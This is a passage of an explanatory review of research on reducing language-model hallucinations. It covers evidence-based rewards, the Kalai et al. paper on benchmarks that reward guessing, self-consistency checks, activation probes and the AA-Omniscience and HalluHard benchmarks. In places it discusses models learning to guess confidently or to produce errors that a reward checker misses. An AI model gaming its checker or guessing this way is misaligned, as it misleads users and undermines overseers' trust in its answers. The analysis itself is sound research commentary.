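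The researchers tested the idea by checking 700 sentences by hand. Only 24% of the sentences with no matches were correct, compared with 81% of those with at least 20. The counts therefore help identify correct sentences, but they do not capture how the subject and object are related. In an earlier example, a model wrongly identified Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal. She was his wife, so their names probably appear together often, and CorVer could reward the false sentence.

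To limit such errors, CorVer also rewards a final answer that matches a reference answer. On two Qwen3 models, training took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 19 hours for four other methods. Its average accuracy across five sets of questions was 35.5%, compared with 32.0% for the best of those methods.

But CorVer penalises a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer, so it can encourage the guessing that Song, Shi and Zhao warned about. A gain in accuracy therefore does not show that the model gives fewer false answers. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 3.0% to 4.9%. If the model attempts most of these questions, nearly all its answers are still false.

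### The human judgement that remains

No rater compares answers during these training runs, but several of the systems depend on earlier human work. CorVer needs questions with known answers, and its designers needed human-labeled sentences to tell that word counts were a useful signal. Human labels can also train the checker.

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a checker on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. They rewarded it for classifying an answer correctly and also for finding the marked passages. The checker then scored another model's answers during that model's training. An answer could earn points for good writing only if the checker found no hallucination in it.

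This arrangement uses a limited set of human labels to score any number of new answers, as a reward model does in RLHF, but here the labels record whether a source supports the text rather than which answer someone preferred. On one set of questions, training reduced the share of answers the checker flagged from 3.3% to 1.0%. The model's creative-writing score rose from 17% to 28%.

The true hallucination rates may be higher than measured, because the same checker supplied both the reward and the final measurements. On RAGTruth's human-labelled test data, the checker had caught only 65% of the hallucinated answers to questions and 61% of the hallucinated summaries. A model trained to avoid being flagged could produce fewer hallucinations or more of the kinds the checker misses, and only a separate check could show which had happened.

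Training on rewards from evidence can also improve on RLHF alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that required combining facts from several supplied documents. Its average accuracy was 19% at the start, 36% after MARCH, 45% after RLHF with a general-purpose reward model, and 50% after both. RLHF alone helped more than MARCH alone, perhaps because these questions test reasoning and following instructions as well as faithfulness to the documents. The result does not show that RLHF makes a model more truthful without documents.

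Researchers at Meta, Alibaba, Huawei, Xiaomi and Microsoft contributed to this work, so interest in such rewards extends well beyond universities. However, the experiments trained open models with at most 14 billion parameters. They show that software can replace human raters in the reward stage. They don't show how far OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have replaced human ratings with software in the factual training of their commercial models.

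## The Nature study on guessing, abstaining and self-checking

Chen, Asai and colleagues' binary reward scored "I don't know" as highly as a correct answer, so the model learned to guess less. Kalai and colleagues argue in their April 2026 *Nature* paper that most tests of language models instead reward guessing, and that developers then choose the models that score best on them.

The paper makes the strongest case that incentives matter as much as checking. In its main experiment, three of four leading models avoided about two-thirds of their errors by comparing two of their own answers, without any outside facts. But self-checking missed the other third, and a score that discourages guessing still requires a grader with the right answers.

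### Why true text still leads to false statements

The paper begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if all the training text is true, a model that fits it well will still make certain errors.

The proof compares generating statements with taking a classification test. Half the items in the test are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible false statements chosen at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. It classifies a statement as true if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible false statements. The theorem is

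$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{gen}} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the share of test items that it misclassifies.
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. "I don't know" can count as valid.
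- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and the share of the source text that they make up.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. Half the dates in the test are true, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is 1/2. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

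The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of mistake. If the model classifies a false statement as true, it generates that statement with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice the statement's weight in the test. If it classifies true statements as false, it gives them too little probability. A calibrated model must then give the missing probability to other statements below the threshold, most of which are false when $|\mathcal{E}|$ is much larger than $|\mathcal{V}|$.

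A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model's $\delta$ is large, as it puts all its probability on a reply that makes up only a small part of the text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions by rescaling some of its probabilities. The theorem therefore explains errors in pretrained models but does not imply that errors are inevitable in finished chatbots, which developers train further.

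### Facts that appear only once

Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn from examples. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's, even if someone has labelled thousands of other dates true or false. Labelled falsehoods do solve the detection problem that Karbasi and colleagues studied, but only because the labels eventually cover every statement.

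A second theorem estimates how many such facts a model will lack. Let $s$ be the share of training examples that contain the only answer to a particular question. With $N$ training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{gen}} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms reduce the bound to about 19% with a billion examples and to only about 8% with a million.

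The link between facts seen once and facts never seen comes from Alan Turing's "missing mass" estimate. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample appear only once, then about a fifth of new examples from the same source will be about something not in the sample. A model's output cannot depend on answers it never saw, so Kalai and colleagues can treat those answers in their proof as if they were drawn at random after training. They also describe an algorithm that memorises every birthday it sees and picks dates at random for the rest. Its error rate nearly matches the bound, so the bound cannot be made much stronger.

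This theorem does not explain every hallucination. Publications usually appear several times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Miscounting letters is another failure of this kind. In OpenAI's preprint of the study, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

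The preprint also reproduces a 2023 comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Under the theorem, a model that stops making errors must lose calibration in the sense of $\delta$, so some loss is compatible with progress. But the loss also makes the model's probabilities a worse guide to when it should decline to answer. Because GPT-4 is now old, the comparison does not show how well calibrated current models are.

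### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, no matter how unsure the model is.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from widely used leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with hallucinations could score 5 or 6. Giving models a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails.

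Two small OpenAI models show how accuracy can hide a difference in reliability. The researchers tested both on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction that only correct answers earned credit, so the model should make its best guess:

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
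| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, instructed to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the first test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the first test came from declining to answer more often. Guessing gave GPT-5-mini about 6 more correct answers per 100 questions but 56 more wrong ones, so declining most of those questions had been the better choice.

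### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - L(1-p)$$

points from giving it. This is above zero when $p(1+L) > L$, so the model should answer only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

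Error penalties are an old idea, and some university entrance exams use them. The penalty $L$ is hard to choose because the harm from an error depends on the question. Making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point and a wrong answer lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

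If a benchmark doesn't disclose its penalty $L$, a model that abstains more often scores best at some values of $L$, and one that answers more often scores best at others. With an open rubric, which states the penalty, a single model can score best at every value by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add open rubrics to the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests have little influence on which models developers choose.

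OpenAI's preprint calls this ability to adjust "behavioural calibration". It differs from stating an accurate confidence percentage beside each answer. If a model gives only wrong answers and attaches 0% confidence to each, its percentages are perfectly calibrated, but a reader who ignores them gets only falsehoods. Behavioural calibration requires the model to withhold those answers.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of open rubrics, that users seldom state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a penalty is stated and still guess in ordinary conversation. The three possible outcomes also leave out much of what a careful person does, such as giving an approximate date, omitting a doubtful detail or asking what the question means.

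### Answering twice

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The *Nature* paper uses SimpleQA to test a simple check for such disagreement. A model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". The tests ran in February 2026 on four models that were then among the strongest available.

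The paper reports each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5 without the check, that is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44. With the check, it is 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14. The same subtraction for all four models gives these figures, accurate to about a point:

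| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | about a third |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | about a third |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | about a third |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about two-thirds |

With self-checking, GPT-5 avoided 30 wrong answers per 100 questions but gave up 7 correct ones. It still answered 56 questions per 100 and got 14 of them, a quarter, wrong. In those 14 cases, it either gave the same wrong answer twice or misjudged two different answers as consistent. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the 56 answers would score about zero in total ($42 - 3 \times 14$), no better than always abstaining.

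Claude Opus 4.5 gained the least from the check, perhaps because it already declined to answer about a third of the questions. It may have been more certain of the wrong answers it still gave.

By ordinary accuracy, the check made every model look worse. Under a penalty of 1, it made every model look better. The experiment also measured what happened when the question stated that penalty:

| Model | Score with neither | Penalty stated | Self-check | Both |
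|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models, and it helped Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as self-checking did. This is good evidence for the argument about incentives, since the instruction contained no facts relevant to the questions. But the models still guessed too often. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no self-check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

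Kalai and colleagues also report that the check no longer reduces accuracy under an open rubric with no penalty for errors. That result depends on a change of method. Abstaining has no benefit under this rubric, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points.

The experiment changed only the instructions, so it does not show what would happen if developers trained models on open-rubric scores. The experiments with retrieval-based rewards are more direct evidence about training.

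### When the grader makes mistakes

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the grader can identify them. SimpleQA supplies a reference answer for each question, so the grader, GPT-4.1, only had to compare the model's reply with it. Changing the incentives therefore still requires an outside check at the grading stage, and someone must have established the facts beforehand.

Suppose the penalty is 3 and a model is 60% sure of its answer. With a perfect grader, guessing earns $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$ points on average, so the model should abstain. Now suppose the grader accepts every correct answer but also 40% of wrong ones. The answer then passes with probability $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.76$, and guessing earns $0.76 - 3 \times 0.24 = +0.04$ points on average, so the model does better by guessing.

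In general, if the grader's false approval rate is $f$ and the intended threshold is $t = L/(1+L)$, guessing pays whenever

$$p > \frac{t - f}{1 - f}.$$

For a penalty of 3, which is meant to require 75% confidence, the actual threshold falls as follows:

| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 70% | 17% |
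| 75% or more | any |

A grader that misses one in ten errors only slightly weakens the penalty for them. But the hurried raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted between 30% and 70% of wrong answers. At 70%, a penalty of 3 would barely discourage guessing, so RLHF with such raters would need more than a new scoring rule.

A developer who knew the false approval rate could raise the penalty to compensate. At a rate of 40%, a penalty of about 5.7 would restore the 75% threshold. But measuring the rate requires gold labels, and the rate can rise during training as the model learns which errors are approved.

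Rejecting correct answers, as VeriScore often does, has the opposite effect. If a grader catches every error but also rejects a fifth of correct answers, a model facing a penalty of 3 should answer only when it is at least 94% sure.

### Errors that a model repeats

The errors that GPT-5's self-check missed are of a type that Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call self-consistent. An error is self-consistent if the model gives an equivalent wrong answer in all of 15 random samples as well as in its most likely reply. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this pattern holds for newer models, self-checking will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

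Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error. They scored them by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector finds a random wrong answer more suspicious than a random right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. On science questions that Llama 3.1 answered, the results were:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
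| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Checking for agreement did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors, as expected, since the samples agree on these errors by definition. The probe did better, but Tan and colleagues had trained it on labelled answers from the same set of questions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) varied the wording of benchmark questions and similarly found that detection methods measure whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct.

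A second model can serve as a partial outside check, even without a search engine, because models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer to a question, the larger Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time. A second model doesn't help with mistakes that both models share, though.

### Training a model to check itself

Answering every question twice and comparing the results costs extra each time. VeriFY, a method that Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do I Really Know?*, instead trains a model to check itself within a single reply. The training examples have six steps:

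1. The model answers a question.
2. A larger model writes a related question that tests the answer, for example by rewording the original or asking about something the answer implies.
3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, with the related question and answer in view.
5. A larger model judges whether the first and second answers to the original question agree.
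6. The example ends with an answer if they agree, or an abstention if they do not.

The model being trained learns to produce the whole sequence on its own, but it could also learn the false answers in the examples. The researchers therefore left those answers visible but did not train the model to imitate them.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they compared VeriFY with two other methods, using the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2:

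| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Training to abstain on questions it had got wrong | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Comparing several sampled answers | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |

VeriFY removed more than half the wrong answers and lost fewer than 3 correct ones per 100 questions. Its advantage over comparing samples was small here but much larger for some weaker models. With Qwen2.5-3B, comparing samples cut correct answers from 55.5% to 14.8%, apparently because the model was poor at judging consistency. VeriFY lowered correct answers only to 50.0% and cut wrong ones from 40.5% to 13.7%.

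The trained model needs no outside source when it answers, but its training relied on outside sources. Altinisik and colleagues used TriviaQA's reference answers to find the model's errors, and two larger models to judge its answers to the related questions. They kept only examples in which the first answer was right and consistent or wrong and inconsistent. The training data therefore excluded every case in which the model's first answer was wrong but its answers were consistent, so VeriFY had no examples from which to learn to catch such errors.

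The benefits carried over to other sets of questions, although many errors remained. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 44% to 56%. The training examples transferred poorly between model families. Gemma 2 abstained on only 1.5% of TriviaQA questions when the researchers trained it on examples generated with a similar-sized Qwen model. A developer would therefore need to generate and check new examples for each model family.

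### Errors that no rewording corrects

Some errors disappear when a user rephrases the question, which suggests that the model has the fact but does not always use it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use this to divide wrong answers into three types:

- A **semantic illusion** is an error that at least one rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects.
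- A **confabulation** is an error for which no variation produces the correct answer or an expression of doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty** covers questions that the model never answers correctly but for which it admits doubt at least once.

The October 2026 study tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The methods received only the original wording of each question.

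Only methods that supplied outside knowledge clearly corrected confabulations, fixing about 20% of those they flagged. Methods that adjusted how the model generated its answer or reviewed the answer afterwards fixed almost none. Seven detectors based on the model's uncertainty led to corrections for 4% of flagged confabulations and 30% of flagged semantic illusions.

This result supports the view that a model needs an outside source for a fact it lacks. The 20% is low, however, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often did not include the missing fact. Their labels also give only an upper limit on how much knowledge is missing, because a model labeled as lacking a fact might still answer correctly if the question were reworded once more.

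The study counted an error as corrected only if the method produced the right answer, so replacing a false answer with "I don't know" did not count, even though it would keep a user from being misled. The study therefore shows that outside knowledge matters for getting confabulated answers right, but not that it is necessary for avoiding them.

Another of its findings supports the incentive argument. When the instructions did not mention expressing doubt, 36% of the wrong answers were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. After Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The change is partly due to how the categories were defined, since one admission of doubt among many variations was enough to reclassify a question. Even so, the models could express doubt about many facts they lacked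 when instructed to.

The remaining 4% were confabulations that the models gave even when they were allowed to decline. These were harder to catch, and detectors based on uncertainty missed half of them. Signals from the models' internal activations detected confabulations better than anything in the wording of the answers did.

### Confidence signals inside the model

A probe on a model's activations might detect uncertainty that the model does not express. But Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether its answer is true.

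The researchers asked Llama 3 and Mistral to complete factual sentences. A model that has never learned about a woman called Brenda Johnston may name Portland as her birthplace without drawing on any stored information about her. If it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the answer is false but draws on a real association, since Obama lived there. To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the model's access to the person's name partway through its computation. If this changed the output more than it did for an average correct answer, they classed the error as based on an association.

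Detectors worked well on Llama's errors that weren't based on such an association, with AUROC scores of 0.86 to 0.93. On errors based on associations, they scored 0.48 to 0.69, which in some cases was no better than chance. The internal activity behind "Chicago" closely resembled the activity behind a correct answer.

Training the model to decline had the same weakness. Cheang and colleagues trained it to refuse one kind of error at a time while keeping its correct answers. It learned to refuse 82% of the errors without an association, but only 33% of those with one. Confidence training therefore works best when the model has no information about the subject, as with the birthday of someone who never appears in its training text.

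Errors based on associations are more common for well-known subjects. For the most popular subjects, Llama answered 52% of questions correctly, made association-based errors on 14% and made other errors on 34%. For the least popular, 94% of its answers were errors not based on associations. If users mostly ask about well-known people and places, the errors they see will include many that probes handle badly.

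Probes may also fail on unfamiliar material. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that both advanced detectors and simple probes performed close to chance on data unlike their training data.

Despite these limits, a probe can make outside checks much cheaper. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims in answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma kept, retracted or corrected it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores served as rewards for reinforcement learning. Each reward cost about one-ninetieth as much as having Gemini judge the same change.

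During training, the researchers ran these probes on the original model's activations, not on those of the model being trained. The trained model therefore could not raise its reward just by changing its own activations, but it could still learn to write text that the probes misjudged.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it chose the best of 32 proposed changes for each flagged claim. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from Gemma making fewer errors in the first place, 13 from repairing flagged claims, and 35 from inserting the changes while Gemma was still writing, which made later errors less likely. Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the probes running when users ask questions.

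The probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts, so they can reproduce its mistakes. They also use the kind of internal signal that Cheang and colleagues found unreliable for detecting false answers based on real associations.

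## AA-Omniscience and HalluHard: how often current models still make things up

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses. AA-Omniscience, one of nine tests that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, deducts a point for each wrong answer. Working from memory, the top model now answers about 79 of every 100 difficult questions correctly and about 12 incorrectly. Published error rates are much higher on HalluHard, a February 2026 benchmark that requires long answers with citations. Even with web search, the best model in those results failed to support 30% of its claims on average.

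### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones, and people reviewed its work. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it would need to look the figure up, the question counts as not attempted.

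Models take the test without a search engine and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares each reply with the reference answer. The outside check therefore comes from published sources, and no human rater has to read each answer.

If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model abstains on $a$ questions, the two main measures are

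$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% means that, of the questions the model did not get right, it answered half wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the rest, not that half of all its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, uses the same definition.

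Multiplying the rate by the number of questions not answered correctly gives the number of wrong answers. In 2025, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting was right 39% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of 100 questions, it missed 61 and gave wrong answers to about 49 of them ($0.81 \times 61$). The same arithmetic works for other models:

| Model and test version | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong ones |
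|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (original) | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (original) | 36 | 31 | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5, high (original) | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (original) | 67 | 24 | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | about 57% | 13% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table because it gave a partial answer or none to 62% of the questions. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong more often than right, so its answers were less reliable than Claude Opus 4.1's despite the lower rate. A model that knows little can still score well on this measure by abstaining. In the v1.1 results, LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

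A model's hallucination rate can also rise without making the model less useful by the benchmark's standard. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The newer model attempted more questions, which added about two correct answers and two wrong ones per 100 questions, so its net score stayed level.

### The latest scores

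Claude Fable 5.2 leads v1.1 with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Because both published figures are rounded, the model's hallucination rate could be between 51% and 63%.

That is half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1 gave on the original test, and the real improvement is probably larger. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. But some of Fable 5.2's answers may have come from another model, because the test ran with a fallback that can redirect some messages. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, such a fallback sent about 8% of tasks in the whole index to Claude Opus 4.8.

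Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places on AA-Omniscience, and the lowest of them scores 64. Other developers' models therefore score 64 or less, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, although Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) places both among the top three models for overall ability.

Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced three weeks before Neon, has the lowest hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, says it hallucinates 4.2% of the time. The number is right, since Artificial Analysis lists a rounded 4%, but the wording suggests about four wrong answers per 100 questions, and the true figure is lower. Voss also reports that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy can't be much above 66%, or its net score would have put it in the top three.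 So it failed to answer about 34 to 55 questions in 100 correctly, and 4.2% of those is only about 1.4 to 2.3 wrong answers.

The 4% also applies only to Carbon's medium reasoning setting. The version that first topped the overall ranking used the high setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, gives that version a hallucination rate of 11%, compared with 4% for Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Carbon was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, which was true at the medium setting but not at the high one.

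Whether Carbon on medium or Fable 5.2 is the better source of facts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 gives at least 13 more correct answers per 100 questions, but also about 10 more wrong ones. It scores higher under the benchmark's penalty of one point per wrong answer. If neither model changed its answers, Carbon would start to score higher at a penalty somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5 points, depending on its exact accuracy. A lawyer or a doctor might well set the penalty higher than that.

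### Why the scores do not identify a training method

A new release may give fewer wrong answers than the previous one because of RLHF, rewards based on retrieved evidence, training to abstain, a larger model or better data. Developers usually change several of these at once. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gain in the overall ranking to fewer hallucinations, but readers can't tell from a benchmark score how Google reduced them.

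Some of the gains may come from larger models storing more facts rather than from better feedback. In its June report, Artificial Analysis attributed Fable 5's lead on AA-Omniscience mainly to higher accuracy, and noted that accuracy among open-weight models rises strongly with size.

A model's settings also affect its rate. Carbon's rate nearly tripled between medium and high reasoning, and if both settings run the same trained model, training can't explain the difference. To show that a training method changes the rate, researchers need to train copies of one model with different rewards and test them under the same conditions, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did with their binary reward. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can run that comparison on Fable or Gemini.

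### HalluHard's conversations and citations

The answers in AA-Omniscience are names, dates or numbers, but people often want an explanation with sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of answer with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic on trial for assault wants a witness to testify that the mechanic said the night before that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether a court would admit the testimony.

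A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, the researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer. Their checker took each claim through these steps:

1. Search the web for the cited source and other evidence, with up to five rounds of queries.
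2. Open the most promising results in full, including PDF files.
3. Select the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. Decide whether the cited source exists as described, and whether it supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. Fan and colleagues cite a claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim accurately cited the paper introducing SimpleQA, but according to that paper, the benchmark's answers must not change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would have passed the claim.

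Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the checker reads the whole answer and marks it as a hallucination if it installs a package, imports a component or calls a function that doesn't exist.

To test the checker, two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims from ten answers about research. This took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The checker agreed with their joint verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. SAFE, which reads only search snippets, scored 81.8% on the second question, and the two students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. These figures are rough because there were so few claims, all from one subject.

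The test also shows roughly how much labour the checker saves. For each model, Fan and colleagues checked up to 4,500 claims about law, research and medicine. At the students' pace, that would take about 375 hours.

The average hallucination rates across the four subjects were:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
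| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Chat) | 75.8% | not tested |
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 77.1% | not tested |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 80.1% | not tested |

The last three are open-weight models, and all did clearly worse than the leading commercial ones. These were strong models at the start of 2026, but newer versions have since replaced them. Each developer's larger or newer models generally had lower hallucination rates, so Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably do better here than their predecessors.

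Errors accumulated during conversations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, because the model could see its earlier answers and built on them. In programming, the error rate fell instead, because follow-up questions narrowed the task from building something to fixing a particular function.

Reasoning helped some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at all three effort levels. More effort also led to longer answers with more references, which gave the models more chances to make errors.

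### Why the two benchmarks disagree

AA-Omniscience and HalluHard rank two older models in opposite orders, so a difference in difficulty alone can't explain a rate of 4% on one benchmark and 60% on the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience (26% versus 81%) but a higher one on HalluHard (79.5% versus 64.8%). GPT-5's reasoning settings in the two tests may not have matched exactly.

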